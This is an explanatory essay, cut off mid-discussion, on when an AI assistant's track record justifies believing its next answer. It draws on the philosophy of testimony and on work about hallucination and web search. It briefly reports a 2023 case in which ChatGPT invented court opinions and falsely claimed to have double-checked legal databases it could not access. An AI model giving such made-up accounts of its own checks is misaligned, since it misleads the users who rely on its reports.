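# When an AI Assistant's Track Record Justifies Trust, and When It Misleads

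## What it means to trust an assistant on its record

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. People who use one every day learn something about how often it is right, and many come to believe its next answer because earlier ones proved correct. This is induction, an inference from observed cases to an unobserved one. Such inferences are common and often sound, and people rely on a mechanic or a cookbook in the same way. But an assistant, unlike either of these, takes questions on any subject, so a good record in one subject can easily lead users to trust it in another, where that record means much less.

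Take one user, Ruth. For months she has put questions to an assistant about Ottoman history, about bread and stews, and about small programs she writes for work. The programs ran, the bread rose, and the dates she looked up matched her books. Now a local election is coming, and she asks the same assistant for the last day on which she can register to vote in her county. It returns a date. If she spelled out her reason for believing that date, it would come to three lines:

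1. The assistant was right in these earlier cases.
2. This case is like them.
3. So the assistant is probably right now.

Philosophers set out the argument in much the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* has the hearer reason that this speaker, or people like this speaker, have generally been reliable about "things like" the claim in question. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a friend reports that he got a puppy, and the hearer's premise is that the friend usually speaks the truth, especially in contexts like this one and on matters in this domain. Both versions use the word "like", and their strength depends almost entirely on which speakers, claims or contexts count as alike.

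How strongly Ruth's record supports trusting a new answer depends on how closely the new question resembles the old ones. If she asks how long to simmer dried chickpeas, the question closely resembles dozens of earlier ones, so the support is strong. If she asks for the county registration deadline instead, her record is the same, but the support is weaker because the question is less like the earlier ones. Ruth can easily overlook the assumption that the questions are alike, because she can remember the programs that ran but has probably never asked herself whether a county deadline resembles a program.

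The deadline question must also share whatever made the earlier answers correct. Many books and web pages give the year the Ottomans took Constantinople, and that year does not change or depend on where the reader lives. A registration deadline may appear on only a handful of pages, it changes from one election to the next, and the right date for another place may be wrong for hers. The two questions are similar on the surface because both ask for a date.

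### The terms

Philosophers use the word "testimony" broadly, for any case of learning something from being told it. Their standard definitions were written for people, and it is disputed whether a program can testify in the full sense. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that some scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs or communicative intentions as humans do. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, claiming that a language model has no internal mechanism for forming, holding or revising beliefs at all. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) avoids the dispute by treating the answers as "testimony-like inputs", which people may use in their reasoning as they would use another person's word. That is enough for Ruth's purposes, because her three lines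 mention right answers but not beliefs, and so apply equally well to a person, a reference book or a program.

A source's track record consists of the answers that someone later found to be right or wrong, together with the share that were right. Building a record therefore requires feedback, which means learning from an independent source whether an answer was correct. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the friend with the puppy has a "great track record" on new pets because the hearer can go to his home each time and see the animal. Ruth's programs give her feedback almost as direct. Her bread gives some too, though a loaf can turn out well despite a wrong baking time. She compared a few of the history answers with her books, but found the rest interesting and believed them without checking. Those unchecked answers are not part of the record, even though they add to her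 sense that the assistant is always right.

Inductive trust is believing a source's new answer because its earlier answers proved correct. Some philosophers would hesitate to call this trust. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, it is widely accepted that trust is more than reliance, since a person who breaks a commitment betrays someone, whereas a shelf that gives way only disappoints its owner. The philosopher Paul Faulkner also recognizes "predictive trust", which is reliance plus a belief that the other party will deliver, and which can end in disappointment but never in betrayal. Inductive trust is close to that. Whether it counts as trust does not affect Ruth's question, which is whether the date is correct.

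The reference class is the group of past questions whose success rate someone applies to a new question. Ruth might choose all the questions she has ever asked, only questions about dates, or only questions about local government, though she has asked none of the last kind. Her question about the deadline belongs to all three groups, and the assistant's success rates on them may differ widely.

### A source, a subject, an answer

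People who say they trust an assistant may mean that they trust it in general, trust it on some subject, or believe one particular answer. Philosophers have long distinguished trusting someone in general from trusting them to do a particular thing. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person may trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after a child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* adds that people rarely, if ever, trust anyone completely, and quotes the political theorist Russell Hardin's formula for the usual case, "A trusts B to do X".

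We usually trust a source of information on a particular subject. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most people's friends are very reliable about which music they like and much less reliable about politics. A single success rate for "what my friends tell me" would therefore average over things that have little to do with each other. The same holds for an assistant. Ruth's record supports trusting her assistant on recipes and small programs, and on history to the extent that she checked. To trust it in general, she would have to assume that those subjects are a fair sample of all the others, and nothing in her months of use gives her a reason to assume that.

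Believing a particular answer is different from trusting its source on the subject. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on testimony describes a stranger who gives directions to a gas station and a hearer who objects that the station closed earlier in the year. The hearer can reject the directions without thinking the stranger is a poor guide to the town. Conversely, Ruth may have no opinion about how reliable the assistant is on election rules and still believe the date it gave. If she believes it because she followed the answer's link to the county's own page and read the date there, she is relying on the county.

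A traveller who asks a stranger for directions knows almost nothing about the stranger and has little chance to test their reliability before walking on. Ruth has months of exchanges with the assistant, so she can judge its reliability much better than the traveller can judge the stranger's on the subjects those exchanges covered, but hardly better on county deadlines.

### Where an answer comes from

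Whether the deadline question resembles the earlier ones depends partly on how the assistant arrives at an answer. It can answer from patterns it learned in training or from web pages it fetches after the user asks.

Every assistant of this kind is built on a language model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes the first stage of training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next word across huge amounts of text. Each prediction leads to small adjustments in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The parameters come to hold a vast amount of information about the world, which the model draws on to answer questions. For example, it can complete "the Ottomans took Constantinople in" with 1453 because text nearly always continues that way, without looking the date up in a file of facts with sources attached. Such patterns are strong where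 the training text contained a fact many times and in many wordings. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models*, a tutorial for users, describes the resulting knowledge as solid on well-covered topics and "thin on anything rare, recent, or niche".

No statement in that text was labeled true or false. As OpenAI explains, the model was trained only on examples of fluent language, and it learned to produce similar text. Later stages of training are meant to remove the resulting falsehoods but only partly succeed.

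This is why right and wrong answers can read exactly alike. Spelling, grammar and the usual form of a date follow regular patterns, and models master them. But a model can't use a pattern to work out a fact that few documents mention, such as a private person's birthday. A model that lacks the fact can still produce a well-made sentence with a plausible date in it. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers behind its work on the problem, it got three different dates, all properly formed and all wrong. OpenAI's public help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that "Confidence isn't reliability". A person who half remembers a date will often pause or hedge, which a listener can take as a sign of doubt. Models can also express doubt or decline to answer, and this can be informative, but smooth wording alone is no evidence that an answer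 is right.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for all its current models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives April 30, 2026. In early December 2026, then, an answer that comes from training alone rests on text that is about half a year old or older. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* also lists some models whose training data ends in 2025 and one whose data ends in August 2023. If the county set Ruth's deadline after the cutoff, the training text cannot contain it, but the model may still produce a date, perhaps the one for an earlier election.

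Web search is meant to fill such gaps. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes how it works. The assistant may start a search by itself when a question would benefit from current information. It typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries, sends them to search providers, and may send narrower queries once it has the first results. It can estimate the user's location from their IP address. It then writes an answer from what it found, often with links to the pages. Ruth's question might become a query for "voter registration deadline" with the name of a county attached. If she uses a VPN, which routes her traffic through another place, the location estimate may be wrong, and the assistant may fetch an accurate page for a different county. The search may also return the page for the last election, or the assistant may misstate the date when it summarizes an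 accurate page. OpenAI warns that results and citations can be "incomplete, outdated, or incorrect" and advises users to open the source and check when its publisher last updated it.

This complicates Ruth's inference. The assistant probably answered many of her questions about history and bread from its training, whereas a question about a deadline is the sort that triggers a search. If so, much of her record reflects one process and the new answer comes from another. Search may well be the better process here, since a county's current page is a better guide than what a model learned from an old one. But months of good recipes are not evidence that the assistant finds the right page and reads it correctly.

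### Trusting too far and trusting too little

Ruth can go wrong by believing the date when her record gives her too little reason to. If the date is later than the real deadline, she may miss it and lose her vote. She can also go wrong by refusing to rely on the assistant when the record does support it. She might spend an evening confirming how long chickpeas take, or reject a correct fix for a program and keep the bug. Mistakes of this second kind are easier to overlook because each does little harm, but someone who asks many questions a day can make a lot of them.

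Some philosophers of testimony argue that it is gullible to accept a report without a positive reason to think it reliable. Others reply, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it is also a vice to be too sceptical when there is no particular reason for doubt. Such scepticism is hard to live by in any case. Marchal and colleagues observe that nobody has the time or capacity to master every subject, so everyone depends on the word of others for most of what they know.

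How much harm an error does depends on the question. A wrong simmering time spoils one pot of chickpeas, but if Ruth misses a registration deadline, she may not be able to fix it until the next election. Calling the county office takes a few minutes, so she has good reason to check the date even if she thinks it is probably right. She could avoid misplaced belief by checking every answer against an independent source, but then she would get little benefit from an assistant that is usually right. Believing every answer would save her that work but leave her unprotected against errors on the questions her record does not cover.

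## Can past accuracy justify belief in what an assistant says?

In her three-line argument, Ruth treats past accuracy as a reason to believe a new answer. Some philosophers think a hearer doesn't need such an argument, because being told something is already a reason to believe it. Others think the hearer needs evidence that the source is reliable, and a few doubt that past success alone can provide that evidence when the source is a system like an assistant.

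### Whether a hearer needs evidence

In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that we believe reports because we have found that they usually match the facts. Ruth's argument fits this view, which is called reductionism. It holds that a hearer's justification for believing what she hears comes from her own perception, memory and inference, rather than from testimony as a separate source.

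Thomas Reid replied in 1764 that small children believe nearly everything they are told and learn from experience to be choosier. If trust came from experience, it would be weakest in small children and grow as they gathered evidence. Reid concluded that people have a natural disposition to believe what others tell them and may rely on it without checking first. On this view, called non-reductionism, being told something is a reason to believe it unless the hearer has a "defeater", such as evidence that the claim is false or that the speaker is unreliable.

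A common objection to Hume is that nobody has checked enough reports. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Alvin Plantinga's example of a five-year-old whose father tells him that Australia is a large country that fills a whole continent. The child believes it without recalling how often his father has been right, and he could not have reasoned that way about the first things he was ever told. James Van Cleve answers that he has confirmed thousands of reports, including many about where to find the beer or the restroom. He says the share of his checks that succeeded matters, not the share of his beliefs that he checked. His answer supports trusting unchecked reports only if they resemble the ones he checked. Jennifer Lackey doubts that they do, because people who report on ancient Greece differ greatly from people who report on objects in the next room. An assistant's answers range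 just as widely, although they all come from one source.

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, defends a more modest reductionism. She agrees that nobody can show from scratch that testimony in general is reliable, but thinks that nobody needs to. A hearer needs evidence only that this speaker is trustworthy about this statement, which means that she is sincere and competent. She is competent if the statement would be true if she sincerely made it. Fricker wants evidence of competence to be independent of the statement. If Ruth already knew the deadline, she could see that the assistant had it right, but she wouldn't be learning the date from the assistant.

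This doesn't require a hearer to investigate every speaker. She may presume sincerity while staying alert for signs of deceit. She may also presume competence on everyday matters that people nearly always get right, such as their own names or what they had for breakfast. On other subjects, surely including an election deadline, she needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

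A track record can provide some of that knowledge, but Fricker prefers an explanation of why the speaker made the statement. When the two conflict, she thinks the explanation should override a bare pattern of past success. For example, a normally accurate person may be a poor guide to a quarrel in which she is emotionally involved. Ruth can't safely rely on this sort of psychology to explain what an assistant says, but she can use what she knows about its training. That gives her reason to expect its reliability to differ between Ottoman history and her county's deadline, even if every date she has checked so far was right.

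Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, objects that research on lie detection undermines Fricker's advice. People who monitor speakers for signs of untrustworthiness do no better than people who trust blindly. This is a serious problem for Fricker's account of sincerity, but it matters less for competence, which hearers seldom judge from a speaker's manner.

Non-reductionists have also tried to show why a hearer may believe a speaker without evidence. Tyler Burge argues that producing an intelligible statement takes rational abilities, and that reason is a guide to truth. An intelligible statement presented as true is therefore a sign that its source tends to get things right. But a rational faculty can malfunction, and Burge's argument would work just as well in a world where most speakers were wrong. C. A. J. Coady argues from how we interpret language. To learn the speech of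 Martians, we would have to match their words to the things around them, and so assume that what they say about those things is mostly true. Peter Graham replies that people could understand each other well and still be unreliable, if poor perception or memory left them with mostly false beliefs about everything beyond their immediate surroundings.

### A source that may have no beliefs

All of these arguments concern human speakers. Fricker's presumptions rest on the common knowledge that most people who seem sincere are sincere and that nearly everyone knows where they work. We have no comparable common knowledge about assistants. If an assistant has no beliefs, it can be neither sincere nor insincere, and Ruth needs evidence of something like competence from the start.

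The non-reductionist arguments are also much weaker for assistants. Burge's step from intelligibility to truth is weaker because a language model learned its intelligible English from text that rational people wrote, but can combine what it learned into a sentence that nobody judged to be true, as happened with Adam Kalai's birthday. Coady's argument does not help Ruth, since she learned English from people and can understand the assistant without assuming that it is mostly right. Plantinga thinks that Reid's natural disposition provides evidence only because people live among speakers who generally tell the truth, and Ruth is trying to find out whether assistants are similar enough to those speakers. Even if a non-reductionist gave assistants the same initial credit as people, OpenAI's public warnings about wrong answers would be some reason for doubt.

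Still, it seems that people can learn things from a machine that talks. Christopher Green gives the example of a computer-generated call from a credit card company about suspicious activity on an account. He argues that the customer who believes the call gains knowledge, and that her belief has the same content and arises in the same way as if a person had called.

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces resistance to machine testimony to three assumptions philosophers usually make. They assume that a testifier must intend to tell someone something, must be open to judgment as a rational and responsible agent, and must be the kind of thing that can be trusted. Freiman accepts that conversational AI meets none of these conditions and proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony". To qualify, the output must state or imply a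 proposition, an AI must generate and deliver it with no other person directly involved, and the user must experience it much as she would a person's testimony. The many people and institutions behind the system remain responsible for the output.

The category describes Ruth's situation well, but it doesn't determine whether she should believe the date. Under Freiman's full definition, a user gains knowledge when these conditions hold and the proposition is true. Read literally, the definition would count a lucky guess as knowledge, because it doesn't require the system to be reliable.

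Fricker's work suggests another way to classify the case. She does not count it as testimony when a listener treats speakers as a "barometer", learning which sounds go with which states of the world without regarding the sounds as assertions. Ruth is not quite in that position, because she reads the answers as English sentences. But she believes them for much the same reason that a barometer owner trusts the barometer, because she has found that they match the facts. If so, her belief can still be justified, but only by how well the answers have matched the facts, without a presumption in favour of speakers.

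Lackey's best-known example gives Ruth a reason to think this could be enough. A teacher believes the Genesis creation story on faith, though she recognizes that the evidence against it is overwhelming. She keeps her religion out of the classroom and teaches her pupils the real age of the Earth. They seem to learn it from her although she doesn't believe it. According to Zimmerman's (2008) review of Lackey's *Learning from Words*, the example shows that the teacher's testimony is a source of knowledge because she is a reliable speaker, whether or not she is a reliable believer.

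Robert Audi doubts that the pupils know the Earth's age, because they rely on the word of someone who would deceive them to keep her job. Others would say that the real testifier is the school board, which does know. Zimmerman accepts the example but thinks Lackey concludes too much from it. He says that among people, liars and flatterers vastly outnumber speakers who conscientiously say true things they don't believe, so listeners are right to care what a speaker believes.

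That is a good reason to care about a human speaker's beliefs, since belief and reliable speech usually go together in people. It has less force against a program whose answers users can check directly. The school board objection is more useful to Ruth because it draws attention to what makes the speaker reliable. The teacher is reliable as long as she follows a sound curriculum. If her pupils asked about something outside it, her record in class would be little help in judging her answer.

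Lackey does not extend testimony to machines, and she is not a full non-reductionist. She imagines someone who finds what looks like a diary in English, dropped by an alien, and argues that the finder needs some positive reason before believing it. Someone who opens an assistant for the first time, knowing nothing about it, is in a somewhat similar position. After months of use, Ruth has such reasons, at least on the subjects she has checked.

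### Magnus on chatbots

If what matters is reliability as a speaker, Ruth needs to know how reliable her assistant is. Philosophers commonly measure reliability by the share of a source's outputs that are true, but Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* (2025) that it makes no sense to report one such figure for chatbots. We could learn nothing about Google's Gemini from a figure for ChatGPT, and the figure might not hold for ChatGPT next month, since engineers keep changing the system. When a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have ridiculed, it may have improved in general, or its makers may have fixed only that answer. Accuracy also varies with the topic and the exact wording of the question. Even a user who knew every detail of the system could not work out how likely its next answer was to be true.

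Magnus then considers five ways people decide whether to believe something they read online. One is to rely on an established authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be one, because it models only what people say and has no independent connection to the world they describe. It therefore produces "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech made without concern for whether it is true. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked legal databases, which it could not consult.

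Readers also judge a source by its style, since someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics. Style is an unreliable sign of knowledge in chatbots, which can write like experts about things they get wrong.

How plausible an answer is provides a better guide, but only for rejecting answers. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science, and it replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. The thesis's name is enough to show that this is wrong. Magnus says a plausible answer deserves less credit from a chatbot than from a person, because a person who sincerely asserts something has distinguished it from a guess, and a chatbot makes no such distinction.

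Ruth's method is closest to what Magnus calls calibration, in which a reader tests a source on the parts of a subject she already knows and, if it does well, believes it about the rest. This is sensible with an ordinary source, because its knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where the reader's does. Magnus found that ChatGPT often explained inductive risk, a widely discussed topic in philosophy, quite well. Only a handful of papers use the name "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", and when Magnus began a conversation by asking about it, ChatGPT said it had no information. But when Magnus asked first about inductive risk and then how it related to the thesis, ChatGPT wrote several paragraphs, often terrible ones. A reader who knew about inductive risk and tested ChatGPT on it would have been misled about the thesis.

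The last method is to compare several sources and believe what they agree on. Magnus thinks asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. A reader who also consults traditional sources might as well skip the chatbot.

Magnus does not claim to have proved that chatbots are never trustworthy, since there may be other methods and people can combine these five. The examples come from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, and web search weakens several of the premises. An assistant that fetches the county's page can use more than the patterns it learned in training. Ruth can also open the link and judge whether the page has authority, even if the assistant has none. Comparing sources also becomes more useful if the answers rest on different pages, since two assistants that found the same outdated page would give the same wrong answer.

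Even when an assistant can search, its style remains a poor sign of knowledge. It still has no single truth rate, and its accuracy now also varies with the pages the search returns. The calibration problem remains too. Ruth may find that an assistant summarizes well-known pages accurately and then ask about a county whose page it fails to find.

Like assistants, people have no single truth rate, and we manage by relying on them subject by subject. Magnus's argument still allows for a narrower rate, such as the accuracy of one version of an assistant on cooking times. But it casts doubt on inferring accuracy in one subject from accuracy in another. With people, we have some idea which abilities go together, and Magnus's experience with the thesis suggests that the same expectations can fail badly with a chatbot.

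### Duede and the AlphaFold2 reply

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, discusses how scientists use deep learning, the family of methods behind language models, to predict and classify. He accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on such models, but denies that "brute inductive considerations", meaning past success alone, can provide the justification. This doubt would apply even to a track record within one subject.

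Duede quickly dismisses the success of deep learning in general as a reason to trust a particular model. Nobody knows how many attempts to train a good model have failed, and those failures would tell us little about a model that works. Scientists look instead at how the particular model performs on test data that was not used to train it. A model that does well on a large test set has an excellent track record, but Duede gives two reasons why it may still fail in use. Training can produce many models that score equally well on the test but behave very differently on real data. And in many fields unusual cases are much more common than they would be in a normal distribution, so even a large test set can miss many of them.

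Scientists could deal with both problems if they could see what rule the model had learned and judge where it would fail. With deep learning they generally can't, because they can read every number in the model but cannot translate the numbers into a rule about proteins or galaxies. Duede concludes that they cannot establish from performance alone the conditions under which the model is reliable.

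He then asks whether we could justify relying on a model in the way we justify relying on instruments or experts. People used mercury thermometers and early telescopes successfully before they understood how they worked. Duede thinks they were justified, because a stable physical process connects the instrument to the world. Mercury will expand in the same way tomorrow. No such process connects a model's output to its subject. Scientists rely on computer simulations because they know the mathematical principles the simulations apply, but they do not know what principles a trained network applies. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's reputation, but only because other mathematicians can examine the proof. If a network has reasons for its output, nobody can examine them in that way. Duede concludes that reliance on deep learning needs a new kind of justification, and he sees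 promise in experiments on how the models behave.

His comparison with thermometers shows why assistants are hard to test. A thermometer measures along a single scale, so someone can test its whole range, but the questions people ask an assistant vary in too many ways for any test to cover. Still, Duede's standard seems too strict for Ruth's purposes. She concludes only that the assistant is *probably* right, so she needs to know that it seldom fails on questions like hers, not every condition under which it fails. Duede's two problems show that a good score can exaggerate the assistant's reliability on such questions, which is a reason to test a model on the kinds of cases people will use it for.

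Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, makes a similar case against a different argument, from Koskinen's *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (2023). Koskinen starts from the widely accepted view that scientists who depend on work they can't check must trust the colleagues who did it, and that such trust is appropriate only towards people who can answer for their actions. Deep learning creates a problem here because no colleague understands everything a network learned in training. Ortmann's counterexample is AlphaFold2, a deep learning system that predicts protein structures. Ortmann argues that scientists can rely on it without trusting anyone to understand its workings, as long as empirical tests have convincingly established its reliability for a given context and trustworthy researchers carried out those tests properly. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*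 (2025) also concludes that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge despite its opacity.

If Ortmann is right, opacity alone does not prevent a track record from justifying reliance. But the phrase "for a given context" limits how far this helps Ruth. AlphaFold2 answers one kind of question, and researchers can compare its predictions with structures measured in laboratories. Ruth's programs and loaves test the assistant in contexts other than registration deadlines. To establish whether it is reliable on deadlines, someone would have to ask it for the deadlines in many counties and compare each answer with the official date. Ruth could then rely on the people who ran the test. She would still have to decide how narrowly to define the context, which is a version of what philosophers call the generality problem.

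### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Suppose someone has run such a test and the assistant did very well. Ruth sees a poster in the library that gives a deadline a week earlier than the one the assistant gave. Should she ignore the poster because the assistant is so reliable, or count it as evidence that the assistant is wrong?

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, discusses "preemptionism", the view that when an authority is reliably better than you on a subject, its verdict should replace your own reasons. Supporters of this view make a track-record argument that if the authority is right more often than you are, you will do best by always following it, and any compromise with your own judgment risks making you less accurate.

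This argument is right that Ruth should side with the assistant when they disagree, but it leaves out what she can learn by comparing their answers. Suppose that on some set of yes-or-no questions the assistant is right 95 percent of the time and Ruth 70 percent, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the assistant is right about 89 percent of the time. When they agree, the shared answer is right about 98 percent of the time. If she discarded her own view, she would give the same answers but be 95 percent confident in all of them, and could not tell which most need checking.

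Lange has other objections to preemptionism. An authority may have overlooked something the user knows, and a system's general success may lead people to assume that it has taken everything into account. People who defer completely may also find it hard to notice when their source is wrong. And a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an opaque diagnosis is left without grounds for it.

He therefore prefers a "total evidence" view, which treats the system's output as one reason among the user's others, though often a weighty one. The user should withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or she has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider. Otherwise she defers, which makes the view closer to preemptionism than its name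 suggests. The main difference is that she keeps her own reasons, such as the library's poster in Ruth's case, and can use them to spot an exception.

Lange thinks few current AI systems will easily qualify as authorities. He says narrow medical imaging systems come close, provided they have undergone rigorous clinical validation and give clinicians a way to question odd results. A general assistant answering a question about a county deadline is very different from those systems.

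### What the record must show

Non-reductionism, if it extends to assistants, is the least demanding view. Ruth may believe the date without any record, and her record matters mainly if it contains errors that give her reason for doubt. Hume would require enough confirmed answers of the relevant kind, and Ruth has none about local elections. For Fricker, the record must be evidence that the assistant is competent on this particular question, and it should fit what Ruth knows about how the assistant produces its answers. Given Lackey's example, Ruth can set aside whether the assistant believes what it says, but she still needs grounds for thinking its statements on this subject are reliable.

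To answer Magnus, she would need evidence that the assistant's accuracy on subjects she knows extends to the one she is asking about. Duede would not accept any record, however long, without some further understanding of when the system fails. Ortmann would accept a record from proper tests in the right context. Lange would also want the record to show that the assistant is better placed than Ruth to answer questions of this kind, and even then she should take the poster seriously.

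## How to build a record and what a run of correct answers shows

You can argue from an assistant's track record only if someone has scored its answers. But people mostly ask questions because they don't know the answers, so they have trouble telling right replies from wrong ones. Ruth asked how the Ottomans taxed their provinces because she didn't know, which makes it hard for her to score the reply.

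### Scoring a source that knows more than you do

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls a version of this difficulty the novice/expert problem. A novice hears two supposed experts contradict each other and must decide which to believe. She has no opinions on the subject that she trusts, so she can't judge the experts by whether they agree with her. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has far more true beliefs about a subject than most people and the skill to find true answers to new questions about it. The novice cares most about the skill, since her question may be new.

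Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she could use:

- the arguments each expert gives, including how well each answers the other's objections
- agreement from other experts
- ratings by people who assess experts, such as the examiners behind a degree
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' track records

Some ways of judging an expert are hard to apply to an assistant. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply may come from coaching instead of knowledge, and assistants reply quickly and smoothly to nearly everything. Agreement among sources helps only if they aren't all repeating one another. Published test scores are the closest thing an assistant has to a degree, but a high score in physics is weak evidence about county deadlines. Bias can matter a great deal where money is at stake. In a study Goldman cites of research on new cancer drugs, 38 percent of the reports sponsored by nonprofits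 reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. But it is hard to see what interest would lead an assistant to misstate a registration date.

He thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, but she would seem to need to know the subject to score the past answers. He answers that a novice may be unable to check a statement at one time but able to check it later. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. On the day itself, anyone in the street there will be able to look up and see. If someone keeps making predictions like this and they keep coming true, a novice can infer, without learning astronomy, that the person has some way of knowing that she lacks.

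Repairs work the same way. A car owner may not know which repair will fix the engine, but she can hear whether it runs afterwards. Similarly, Ruth couldn't tell a good fix for her programs from a bad one until she ran them. She will also be able to check the assistant's answer about her registration deadline once the election is over, but by then that will only help her judge its next answer.

Goldman adds that a correct answer is better evidence when there were many ways to be wrong. A doctor who picks an effective medicine out of tens of thousands has almost certainly not guessed. If Ruth asks whether registration is still open, a coin toss has an even chance of being right, but an assistant that names the right date out of sixty plausible ones is unlikely to have guessed. So twenty correct dates are stronger evidence of reliability than twenty correct yes-or-no answers.

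He admits that novices can seldom get such records. A juror can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. But once a novice has verified a few experts, she can use them to assess others. Ruth can do this with answers she can't check herself. If she has good reason to trust the county clerk on deadlines, she can rely on the clerk to tell her whether the assistant was right.

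### Does the scoring itself take expertise?

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that people use Goldman's five kinds of evidence, often successfully. He denies that this evidence can help someone who really doesn't know whom to trust, because applying each test properly takes expertise the novice lacks. To know whether scientists agree too readily with each other, for instance, she would have to know how much members of that field ought to rely on each other's work. Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when an expert in one field passes judgment on a question in another. Levy thinks a novice who judges between experts does something similar and is at least as unreliable.

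His example for track records is a car mechanic. If your new brake pads work well, you have evidence that the mechanic is good at replacing brake pads, but not much evidence that the old ones needed replacing. You could ask how often your friends' mechanics recommend new pads, but your friends may drive on different roads or brake harder. A proper comparison would need a large sample of drivers assigned to mechanics at random. In long-running public disputes, even the signs of success are in doubt. Economists and epidemiologists still disagree about whether the COVID lockdowns did more good than harm, so a novice can't score either group's predictions by looking at what happened.

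Levy concludes that track records and the other tests let people extend trust they already have, but don't give that trust a foundation. Ruth trusts a history book because she trusts its publisher, and when the assistant's dates match the book, she extends some of that trust to the assistant. If she had started with an unreliable book, carefully checking against it would have misled her.

This is right, but it is less of a problem for Ruth than for someone choosing between climate scientists and their critics. Nobody seriously disputes what a county's deadline was or whether a program ran. Levy accepts that some records are easy to read, but replies that disputes about such matters tend not to last. Ruth wants to know how often the assistant is right on questions whose answers somebody reliable already knows. She has no lasting dispute to settle, so she needs only a sound source to check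 the assistant's answers against.

A record of successful projects can hide a good deal of bad advice, because a good result shows that the advice worked, but not that it was necessary. Suppose an assistant tells a user to rewrite half of her program, and the new version works. She has learned that the rewrite was sound, but a one-line change might have worked just as well.

Someone who scores an assistant by whether it seems to be working will end up with an almost perfect record for almost any assistant, because this method counts only obvious failures. Levy also remarks that he can easily tell ChatGPT working as designed from ChatGPT breaking down, since when it breaks down it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. But a wrong date in a well-written sentence looks exactly like ChatGPT working as designed.

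### When early luck looks like skill

Records can mislead even when they are public and correctly scored. Huang's *Track Records* demonstrates this with a computer simulation of a scientific community. The simulated scientists estimate how often a coin lands heads, choosing among six possible values from 0 to 100 percent. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and revises her estimate, some more accurately than others. She also moves towards the average opinion of the colleagues who have best predicted past tosses. Scientists differ in how much weight they give to colleagues and in how good a record they require, from the top 5 percent to the top half.

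Averaged over 600 runs, this made the community less accurate than one whose members kept the same records but relied only on their own tosses, even though the less able scientists could learn from the better ones. In the first rounds, some scientists had excellent records because they had been lucky. Others adopted their opinions, and the errors spread. By the time there had been enough tosses to make the records reliable, the scientists' opinions had become too similar for the records to distinguish them. If the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, someone who believes 70 percent and someone who believes 72 percent will predict the tosses about equally well.

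Huang then tried two remedies. The scientists became much more accurate when they waited for 50 tosses before using records to decide whom to listen to. They improved only modestly when half of them chose their informants at random. This kept any small group from dominating, but it also meant that they sometimes listened to colleagues with poor judgment. Huang also discusses a more optimistic model by Bruner and Holman, in which agents learn slowly whom to consult and the unreliable ones come to rely on the reliable ones. Together, the two models suggest that the main danger is acting on records too early.

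Unlike Ruth, these scientists all gather their own evidence, and none is a complete novice. But a short record is largely luck for her too, and her opinions may also merge with the assistant's. If she learns most of her Ottoman history from the assistant, its later answers will tend to agree with what she already believes, and the agreement will feel like confirmation. She needs an independent check, as the coin is for the scientists, such as a book she chose without the assistant's advice.

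### What people do with a record

People may not respond to an assistant's record, whatever it could justify. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. To give the assistant a record, the researchers instructed it to argue for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. The fifth conversation, in which they also chose the assistant's answer, tested what difference the record made. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, while others received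 no feedback.

The third experiment offers the cleanest comparison because the researchers randomly chose which of the 420 students got feedback. It left out the assistant that was right half the time. Among students who got feedback, 67 percent adopted the assistant's fifth answer if it had always been right before, and 21 percent did if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 percent and 48 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

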